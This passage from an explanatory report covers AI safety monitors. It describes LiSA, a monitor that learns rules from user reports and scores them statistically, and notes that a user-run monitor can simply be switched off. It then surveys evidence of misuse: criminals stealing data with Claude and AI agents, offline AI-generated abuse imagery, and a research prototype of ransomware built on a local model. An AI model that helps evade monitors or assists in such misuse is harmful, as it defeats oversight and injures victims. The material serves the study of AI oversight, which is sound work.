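Here, s is the number of cases that supported the rule and f is the number that contradicted it. The Beta distribution describes how accurate the rule might be, given that record. The score is the 5% quantile of this distribution, so there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is higher. With no contradictions, one supporting case gives a score of 22%, ten give 76%, and twenty give 87%. The monitor does not use a general rule until the rule's score passes a threshold, which can be higher for rules that allow actions than for rules that block them.

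In simulated use, LiSA worked better than other ways of giving a monitor memory, even when 20% of the users' reports were wrong. Its rules are ordinary text, so the lawyer could read and correct them, but she could only report mistakes she noticed. A monitor run by the user can protect that user, but other people can't rely on it because someone who wants to do harm can switch it off.

### Evidence of harm

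Public evidence includes many serious cases of misuse of hosted models. Anthropic's threat report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals who used Claude took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another, they extracted data belonging to about 200 organizations from a software provider, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic stopped their use of Claude only after they had taken the data.

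Some of the clearest evidence about open models concerns images. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in a single month on one forum for child sexual abuse material, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. It reported that offenders could download what they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect the activity.

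There is less evidence about open language models. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files for ransom) that used a locally run copy of gpt-oss to write its code. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, which showed that such an attack was possible but wasn't part of a criminal campaign.

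We can't tell from the number of known cases which kind of model does more harm. Hosts find misuse in their own records, but an attacker who runs a model at home leaves no such record, and the victim usually can't tell which model the attacker used. The shortage of reports about local language models is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe. There are many reports about hosted models partly because hosts look for misuse.
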